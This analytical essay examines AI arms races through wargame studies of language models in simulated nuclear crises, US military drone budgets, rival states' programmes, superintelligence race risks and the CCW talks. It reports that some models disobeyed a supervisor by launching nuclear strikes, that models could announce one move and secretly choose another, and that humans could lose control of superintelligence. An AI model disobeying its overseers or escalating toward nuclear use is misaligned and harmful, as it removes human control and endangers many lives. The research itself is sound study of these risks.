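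In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy finds that people who feel their state is powerful see more threats, apparently because a sense of power makes them rely on gut feeling and prior beliefs. The evidence includes experiments in China and the United States and a reanalysis of a survey of Russian elites. If this holds for governments, news that a rival is weak could remove one reason for fear but also make officials feel stronger, and so more inclined to see danger elsewhere.

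Unlike survey respondents, players in a laboratory game bear the consequences of each other's choices. In one such game, based on the security dilemma, players could sometimes reassure each other, but they cooperated less often than theory predicted. Success also depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start. This is discouraging for arms control between bitter rivals, who start with the least trust.

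### From respondents to cabinets

The experienced officials who decide whether to build missiles might react differently from members of the public, but the difference may be smaller than it seems. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions.

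Cabinets also decide in groups, which may not correct individual errors. For *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and colleagues ran three large group experiments on biases that favour conflict, such as reading hostile intent into a rival's acts. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, then changed it less in response to new information. A government that hopes to reassure a rival with a friendly gesture may therefore find a committee harder to persuade than a single leader.

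*Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, reports that quick, intuitive thinking pushes people towards the deterrence model, while careful thought pushes them towards diplomacy. The evidence includes an experiment that put participants under time pressure. If military AI leaves commanders less time to think, it could make them more hawkish even if nothing else about the rivalry changes.

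Effects measured in surveys may still be smaller in a real crisis. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) found in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* that adding context to a scenario weakens the effect of whatever the experimenter varies, and a real crisis has far more context than any questionnaire. Surveys are therefore likely to be a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

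### Early games between language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of language models acting as national leaders. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each led an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three opening scenarios (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

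All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in the neutral opening, on a scale where a peaceful act scores −2 and a nuclear one 60. But most of the increases between the start and end of the simulations were too small to rule out chance. In the neutral opening, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions. Such actions made up about 0.2 per cent of the choices of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and 7 per cent of those of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

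Military capacity rose for every model in every starting scenario, although the nations could disarm and would have gained political stability by doing so. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms-race dynamic. It is weak evidence of a race driven by fear, because the nations might have armed just as much if their neighbours had held back. Some nations also had instructions to seek a change in the world order, so ambition was present even in the neutral scenario. In one run, GPT-3.5's justification for a full nuclear attack on a newly nuclear neighbour contained both fear and ambition: "to neutralize their nuclear threat and establish Red's dominance in the region".

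In *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of threat and opportunity. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models, which generally made catastrophic choices more often when their task was to resist an invasion than when it was to seek hegemony. This suggests that a threat affects the models more than an opportunity does. But an invasion is a real attack, so the comparison does not show how a model treats a rival that merely looks suspicious. According to Fujimoto and Benz, better reasoning did not reduce the danger in these tests, and some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

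### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play longer crises against each other: Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model, playing a leader, assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and only the player affected knew it was an accident.

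Each model led a state 14 times, 12 times against other models and twice in a game against itself. The table converts Payne's percentages into counts.

| Highest level reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
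| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 (both after accidents) |

Payne concludes that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. This figure may be too high because it counts every choice at or above that level, and some of the higher levels are threats. A model that jumped straight to a strategic threat would count as having used a weapon.

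GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games. It reached the tactical level in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. A leader losing as a deadline approached knew that the defeat would be final. Some of the scenarios with deadlines also involved fear of a first strike or the fall of the regime, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of threats.

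The outcome also depended on which models played. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the crisis reached a strategic nuclear threat and ended after 16 turns. This result is closer to Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which the outcome depends on which kinds of player meet, than to a structural account of the security dilemma, which would predict similar spirals in both games.

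No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models wrote a good deal about fear of the rival but showed little fear of war. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

The instructions could explain some of this more simply. The game had winners and losers, and the prompts described one of the leaders as unpredictable. In some scenarios, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne counts the models' references to closing windows of opportunity as strong support for the theory that rising and declining powers fight over such windows, but the models were partly repeating the prompt.

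### How much the prompt matters

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) used a two-player game in which the rival posed no danger. A model advised Alpha, the only nuclear power, on its last move. The rival could not retaliate, and Touchent told the model in the prompt that a launch would win at once. Touchent tested nine models in four languages and ran each combination 30 times.

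In one scenario Alpha was already winning and had nothing to fear, yet five of the nine models still launched in at least 68 per cent of runs, whatever the language. An instruction to win can explain those launches, but fear cannot. Several models had refused to answer when Touchent asked about nuclear use directly, so framing the scenario as an academic game also affected the results.

Other models responded strongly to wording. In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. Switching from English did not always reduce launches, since Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less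 often in Japanese but in every run in French and Portuguese.

The largest study of the subject, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses single questions instead of games. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which real state the model advised, and asked every version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

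All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| A final move against a rival that could not retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| A long crisis with a deadline | 8 of 8 attempts, counting higher-level threats |
| A long crisis without a deadline | 1 of 6 attempts, counting higher-level threats |
| A single question about a crisis involving a real state | Under 2% of answers |

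How likely this model is to use nuclear weapons depends on the rules, the goal and the options the researchers wrote, so a single number can't describe it.

Jensen and colleagues also came close to testing fear directly. They added two sentences to some crisis prompts, the first saying that the state's survival was at stake and the second raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased nuclear choices significantly in three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the cause could be the threat to survival or simply the mention of a strike.

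Changing which state the model advised had a larger effect. Averaged across models, nuclear choices made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier benchmark, had found models especially aggressive when they played the United States, but it covered a wider range of foreign policy decisions. The models may be imitating what people have written about each state, some of which is accurate. For example, a quarter of sampled answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

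### Models and arms control

A model's caution in a crisis did not predict whether it would cooperate with arms control agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the crisis questions and never chose to use nuclear weapons, yet it declined to cooperate more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini and the Chinese model GLM declined about 70 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model ERNIE cooperated in more than half of their answers.

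These refusals arose partly because the format allowed only cooperation or non-cooperation. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of the arms control questions with "none of the above" as a third option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions each time. Real negotiators do much the same, so the yes-or-no figures probably make the models look more hostile to agreement than they are.

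### Language models as advisers

None of these games can show why Germany built its fleet or why the Soviet Union built so many missiles. A model was trained on accounts of those events, so when its answers resemble a Cold War strategist's, it may only be repeating what strategists wrote. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by a researcher who uses models to simulate a war over Taiwan, describes the aim as exploration, not prediction. Running a scenario hundreds of times may reveal a path to war that planners had overlooked, but the share of runs that follow that path is not the probability that a real crisis would follow it.

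The results matter more directly if armed forces take advice from language models. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have already formed partnerships with leading AI companies. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, but an adviser can influence a decision without making it. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They found that presidents chose conflict more often when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the presidents' own views. A model that tends to give hawkish advice might have a similar influence.

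A model may also give a different answer when asked the same question a minute later, which most human advisers would not. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not notice the inconsistency. An official who already fears the rival may also word the question to describe the situation as a threat to national survival. That wording would make some models more likely to recommend a nuclear option, and the official might take the recommendation as independent confirmation of the fear.

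Fear could also give governments a reason to automate. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because humans then have less control over whether to carry it out. A government that fears its rival might want that credibility, but the reduced human control is also a reason for a government that fears an accidental war to avoid automation.

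## Budgets and programmes for military AI

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race, relying mainly on a budget figure. The research service Bloomberg Government had estimated that the US defence department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 budget year. That was about 0.7 per cent of the department's budget, far too little to produce the abnormal growth that Wallace's definition of an arms race requires. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the rest of the definition.

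He also argued that a general-purpose technology increases a state's power mostly by strengthening its economy. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by only 7 per cent. States may therefore compete to adopt AI in every industry without competing in arms. That argument still holds, but the budget figure is out of date because the Pentagon has since asked for far more.

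### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. A Defense One commentary, *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, describes why the programme was in trouble by 2025. Many of the systems on offer were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The drones the Pentagon chose had technical faults, worked poorly with existing command systems and cost too much to build in large numbers. The Pentagon also failed to buy software that could direct large groups of different drones. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from other programmes, and Congress complained that it could not see the long-term costs.

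In late 2025 the Pentagon closed Replicator and gave its work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). DAWG focuses more on software that can run on any cheap drone. The company Shield AI, for example, is to fit its Hivemind piloting software to a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS.

DAWG received $225.9 million for 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, $1 billion of this would come from the ordinary annual budget and $53.6 billion from a separate bill. Some press reports give the request as $53.6 billion, which is the separate bill alone, or as nearly $55 billion, which is the total rounded up.

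The separate bill would use reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some tax and spending measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion from this bill, on top of an annual budget of $1.15 trillion. Jules Hurst, the acting head of its budget office, said reconciliation money had more flexible timing and suited one-off increases and fast-changing technology. DAWG lacks the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit $54.6 billion in one year, but Defense One reports that it would have up to five years.

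The Pentagon also asked to increase funding for an office that lends to manufacturers of critical technology from $1.5 billion to $20.2 billion, and put nearly all of the $20.2 billion in the same separate bill as DAWG's money. The size of DAWG's increase therefore reflects the administration's plan to use one-off money as well as any alarm about drones.

### What Congress did with the request

Senators who write the annual spending bills were already sceptical of the separate bill in June, Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'*. In July, Republicans were discussing a much smaller framework of $95 billion, including $73 billion for defence and intelligence, according to Yaffee (2026) in *Mike Rogers supports reconciliation package to fund the military*.

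Republicans then lost the November midterm elections, and Democrats will control the House of Representatives from January. Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that Republican senators made a last attempt at the $350 billion version, but House Republicans said it could not pass without matching spending cuts. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, still called reconciliation an option. By then the chairman of the House budget committee was warning colleagues not to waste their last days in power on a bill that could not pass the House.

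The annual defence bills moved slowly. In June a House committee approved one worth more than $1 trillion by 34 votes to 27, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its own drafts on 16 November. On 4 December negotiators were still working on a stopgap bill to keep the government open after 11 December, according to Rosenberg's *Quote of the Day* (2026). So two months into the 2027 budget year, Congress had provided none of the $53.6 billion.

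The Senate draft gives the missile contracts in the one-off request priority over DAWG. It moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion request, about a fifth, into the annual budget, according to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft. The Pentagon had asked for $43.4 billion in one-off money to start long-term missile contracts, and the draft provides $40.6 billion for such contracts. DAWG gets an additional $3 billion, less than 6 per cent of what it was to receive from the separate bill, and the committee spread its drone money across the armed services.

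In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee explained why it preferred annual funding. It argued that manufacturers invest when they expect steady orders, and that the Pentagon had been slow to use the last round of one-off money, which Congress passed in 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The committee also wrote that American operations in 2026 had shown how small munitions stocks were.

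These are good reasons to fund missiles first, but domestic interests may also have influenced the choice. The draft includes $4.1 billion for 25 additional F-35 fighters, more than it adds for DAWG. The F-35 has far more established support than DAWG, an office created in 2025. In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had suggested that if the separate bill failed, the Pentagon could instead give up some of its most advanced and expensive weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

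### Repeating Scharre's test

The table compares Scharre's figure with those for 2027.

| Spending | Amount | Share of the defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% of just over $700 billion |
| DAWG, full request for 2027 | $54.6 billion | 3.6% of $1.5 trillion |
| DAWG, request without the separate bill | $1 billion | 0.1% of $1.15 trillion |
| Drones and defences against them, Senate draft for 2027 | $6.2 billion | 0.6% of $1.07 trillion |

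The rows measure slightly different things. Drone budgets cover airframes and motors as well as AI, and leave out AI for other purposes, such as intelligence analysis. Even so, the full request's share of the budget would be about five times the share that Scharre found too small. If DAWG took five years to spend the money, it would spend an average of about $11 billion a year, or between 0.7 and 1 per cent of the budget. Under the Senate draft, the share is close to the 2020 figure.

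Wallace's threshold applies to the growth of all military spending, so AI's share of the budget is only indirect evidence. A US budget of $1.5 trillion would have easily passed the threshold for one year, since SIPRI put spending in the whole of the Americas at $1.065 trillion in 2025. But most of that increase was unrelated to AI, and an arms race requires at least two states. On SIPRI's latest figures, Chinese and Russian spending was growing at rates well below the threshold, so Scharre's conclusion still holds.

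A narrower test might give a different answer. The race between Britain and Germany before 1914 was mainly about one type of ship, so total budgets might not show how intense it was. American spending on autonomous weapons is growing much faster than 10 per cent a year. Even the Senate's additional $3 billion is 13 times what DAWG received in 2026. But the test would also need figures for a rival's spending on autonomous weapons, which SIPRI's totals do not provide.

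Defence budgets also leave out what private companies spend to develop AI that armed forces later use. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, through Palantir's Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran. The armed forces paid for access, but private investors had financed most of the cost of building such a model. A state can therefore gain a great deal of military AI with little growth in its defence budget.

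Scharre recognised that states might compete in ways that budgets do not measure. He compared a contest over the speed of decisions with the evolution of predators and prey, which can both become faster without either gaining an advantage. Automated trading has already caused sudden market crashes. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too quickly, but states have no regulator that could halt a battle.

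### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. It is to have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate service. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants to bring purchasing and operations together, so that soldiers, engineers and companies can change equipment quickly as they learn what works.

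The Autonomous Warfare Command is still mostly a plan. The Project Agincourt team has a year to prepare for it, and the Pentagon needs legislation from Congress to establish it by the target date of 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the team's leaders issued near-term deadlines on 30 November. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported that the start-up money is to come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass. The command could still matter without that money. Replicator failed partly because it had no permanent home, whereas a four-star commander could fight for a regular share of later budgets.

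Supervision has not kept pace with these ambitions. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgement", and Defense One reports growing concern in Congress that this rule is unsuited to thousands of drones operating at once. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one office to oversee the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that, according to Congress's auditors, the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

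Armed forces already tolerate many accidents. Scharre notes that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all American military deaths. Such losses in ordinary training and operations suggest the Pentagon might accept considerable risk to field new AI systems quickly, even without pressure from a rival.

### What is known about Ukraine, China and Russia

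In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, technology investor Ferguson (2026) collects figures on drones in several countries. They give a sense of scale, but they come from different kinds of sources and do not count the same things.

| Country | Drone production | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10 million in 2026 | A forecast by President Volodymyr Zelensky |
| China | 8–15 million in 2026 | Expected output of all Chinese manufacturers |
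| United States | 300,000 by 2027 | A Pentagon plan from December 2025 for military drones |
| Russia | "Mass" production | No number |

Ukraine's figures are the easiest to interpret because its forces use drones every day. Ferguson puts current production at 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, or about 4 to 7 million a year, so the forecast of 10 million assumes rapid growth. The Ukrainian armed forces counted more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, and 180,000 Russian military targets hit in May 2026 alone, though they have an interest in showing allies that their methods work. Whatever the exact numbers, drones now cause most Russian casualties, and manufacturers work directly with front-line units and change their products within weeks.

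It is much less clear how much of this is AI. Ukrainian forces use AI to find targets in satellite images and in video from drones, hacked security cameras and phones. Ferguson also describes networks of thousands of defensive drones that are "increasingly AI-controlled". But a drone with a human pilot is not an autonomous weapon, and a count of drones does not show how many can select and attack a target without a human pilot.

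The Chinese figure is a poor guide to military strength. Ferguson apparently takes it from statistics on DJI, a company best known for civilian drones. His evidence that China leads in controlling swarms includes public displays in which a single system coordinated more than 30,000 drones, but flying in formation through an empty sky is much easier than finding targets while an enemy jams the signals. Ferguson also points out that China has not fought a war since 1979 and so has little battlefield data for training military AI.

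Evidence of Chinese thinking is also indirect. Scharre reports that some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, while American writers have used "hyperwar" for much the same idea. These writings suggest that analysts in both countries see the same pressure to automate, although they are scholars' speculation and not official doctrine.

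Ferguson argues that the flight of about a million people from Russia after it invaded Ukraine badly damaged the country's technology industry. He says Russia lags in AI, from chips to advanced models, although it mass-produces drones. He may be right, but Russia keeps most of its defence budget secret, and much of the available information comes from the Ukrainian side. For example, his statement that Russian casualties vastly outnumber Ukrainian ones rests on a private conversation with an investor in Ukraine's defence industry.

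China clearly has the factories to build a very large drone force, but it is unknown whether it is building one at an abnormal rate. American planners are therefore in much the same position as the British officials who looked at German shipyards in 1909 and worried about what Germany could build. Because drones are dual-use, China can acquire this manufacturing capacity through ordinary commercial growth, without any military decision that an outsider could detect.

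### Why the United States wants more autonomous weapons

Officials give fear of rivals as a reason for these budgets and programmes, though such statements alone are weak evidence of their motives. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in its explanatory statement that its defence bill reflected the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", namely China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon had likewise presented Replicator as a response to China.

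The United States seems to have been learning from other countries' wars more than reacting directly to a rival's arms, as states do in Richardson's equations. Replicator began in 2023, more than a year after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. Ferguson argues that by 2024 it was clear in Ukraine that drones would dominate future wars. The Pentagon published its plan for 300,000 drones in December 2025, about three months before the war with Iran began. When Hegseth announced the new command, he cited Ukraine's ability to adapt quickly and did not point to any particular Chinese deployment.

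Such lessons can still increase fear of a rival. Once Ukraine had shown that cheap drones could stop armoured vehicles, China's drone factories looked more dangerous, even if China had done nothing new. Technical momentum and fear can therefore act together, as they did when the first dreadnought reduced the value of older battleships. Changes in American orders would help to show which is the main cause. Orders should follow intelligence about Chinese forces if it is fear of China, and what works in Ukraine and the Middle East if it is technical momentum.

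Industry has direct access to the people planning for these weapons. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, was a special guest at Hegseth's speech. Hegseth also named Luckey and Elon Musk among the directors of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare and the technology the United States will need for it. Both men lead companies that could sell that technology to the Pentagon. Some of the advice about future threats therefore comes from people who could profit from the response, as it did when British arms companies warned about Krupp. This does not prove that Luckey and Musk created the demand, and the Pentagon has good reason to consult people who know the technology.

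Companies do not always push towards confrontation, however. Ferguson complains that American technology companies have weakened export controls on China because they want to sell there. The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Commercial interests appear to have prevailed in that case, since a government driven mainly by fear of Chinese AI would hardly want to supply the hardware for it.

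The failure of the $350 billion bill also suggests that most members of Congress did not expect China to overtake the United States soon. If they had, the debt would probably have mattered less to them. Representative Eli Crane told Santaliz in November 2026 that he was not against funding the Pentagon but objected to adding the cost to the debt. In March 1909, by contrast, one alarming speech weakened opposition in Parliament to a larger navy. The bill covered missile defence, munitions and much else, so its failure does not reflect views on drones alone.

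The evidence suggests that fear of China helped to start the American programme and still helps to justify it, but that lessons from recent wars better explain when it grew. Ambition is also hard to rule out as a motive. Hegseth said he wanted American "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come", which a government might seek either to be safe or to get its way.

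### The case for racing

Ferguson makes one of the fullest recent arguments for competing harder. He expects AI to take over the control of most weapons, for four reasons:

- No human organisation can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day.
- AI is already better than people at navigating, identifying targets and evading defences.
- People react too slowly to stop an attack by thousands of drones.
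- Cheap chips let each drone carry its own AI, so that jamming its communications matters less.

Weapons without crews can be smaller, faster and cheaper because they do not have to protect anyone or return to base. If this is right, a state that stays with expensive crewed ships and aircraft will lose to one that does not. Ferguson compares the investment a superpower will need with US and Soviet spending on nuclear weapons. He thinks agreements to limit AI weapons would fail because states can easily hide software.

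He is persuasive on the military value of drones, since Ukraine has used them to hold off a much larger army. His claim that AI "strongly favors major powers" is more speculative. In both of his main examples, Ukraine against Russia and Iran against the United States, the smaller country did better than expected. He attributes this to outdated and badly run armed forces on the larger side, and argues that with tens of thousands of AI drones a day the United States could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets. Nobody has fought such a war, so his argument can't be checked. His diagnosis also weakens the case for simply spending more, because Replicator showed that a slow purchasing system can waste a large budget as easily as a small one.

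Ferguson discloses that he is a partner in six AI investment funds and owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and several AI start-ups. He would therefore profit from a large increase in spending on AI, although his criticism of technology companies goes against his financial interest in some of these holdings.

The US government also wants to move faster. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memo pressing national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, and told the FBI and the office that coordinates US intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). A month later, *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argued that the Pentagon, too, lacked the funds to match its AI strategy.

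### A different race, to superintelligence

Much of the talk of an AI race is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence rather than weapons. AGI would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence would far surpass them. A state can be ahead in AGI research and behind in AI weapons, or the reverse. Ferguson himself describes the United States as having the world's leading AI industry but no competitive drone industry. DAWG's drones would do little to help anyone build superintelligence, so a country could reasonably buy more of them while trying to avoid a race to AGI.

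The two contests are connected because AI with more general abilities could improve almost any weapon, and some writers think the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that trying to build it first would be a mistake. The paper names three dangers: a rival could win, the race could cause a war, and humans could lose control of the AI.

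The first danger is that at most one country can win a race, and it may not be the United States. This is an incomplete argument against racing, because a country that stays out can also be overtaken. The argument is stronger if the rival would not otherwise have raced.

War could start in several ways. Because AI systems are hard to count, both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A state might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because China claims the island and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

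The third danger, which earlier arms races did not involve, is that people could lose control of the technology. Developers can build powerful AI faster if they do not stop to make sure that it pursues the goals they intend. A race would leave less time for that work, make rivals more secretive and discourage them from sharing safety research. The least careful competitor might then decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials who think losing the race is unacceptable may tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control.

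Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who supports racing, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, then negotiate international rules from a strong position. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then accept American terms. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to slow down, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the size of the lead, because a country only a few months ahead would have little time for safety work.

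Whether the race can be avoided depends largely on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They find little evidence of such a goal in its public statements or actions, and they see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people in or linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and some of those involved may be deliberately exaggerating the Chinese threat.

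This is a reasonable reading of the public evidence, but China could pursue superintelligence through companies that look like ordinary commercial competitors, so a lack of evidence means less than it would for battleships. A government can also easily profess restraint in public. Ferguson takes the opposite view, that neither country would accept limits on AGI, but he offers no direct evidence of Chinese plans either. The United States underestimated Soviet missiles in the 1960s, which is a reason not to assume that the calmer reading is safer.

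American statements could also persuade Chinese leaders that the United States is racing. They may then decide that they have to race as well, much as the peaceful governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model arm because they expect others to. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress publicly recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has since written that "whoever wins AI, wins".

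## Negotiation and verification for military AI

While armed forces made plans to buy autonomous weapons, diplomats in Geneva argued about whether to limit them. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict incendiary bombs, blinding lasers and a few other weapons. The treaty has no inspectors, and its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

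### The Geneva decision of November 2026

In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Work could therefore start before the members had agreed whether the rules would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a single draft from 2024 onwards. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view.

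On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 members had agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At a review conference that opened on 16 November, the members took up the unresolved question of whether to negotiate a treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set the end of 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

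*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the account relies partly on informal conversations, but it shows how far the proposal shrank in a week.

| Stage | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
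| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
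| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The members adopted the last version on 21 November. The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The members will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and Russia and the United States will still have a veto. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Both reactions are reasonable, because the members had never before agreed to write an instrument on these weapons but have promised nothing about what it will contain.

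The drafting is also due to end after several military deadlines. The Pentagon plans to have 300,000 drones by 2027 and to establish its Autonomous Warfare Command in October of that year. Activists say drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in widespread use, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By the end of 2028, governments may have to give up weapons they already rely on, which is harder than giving up weapons they have only planned.

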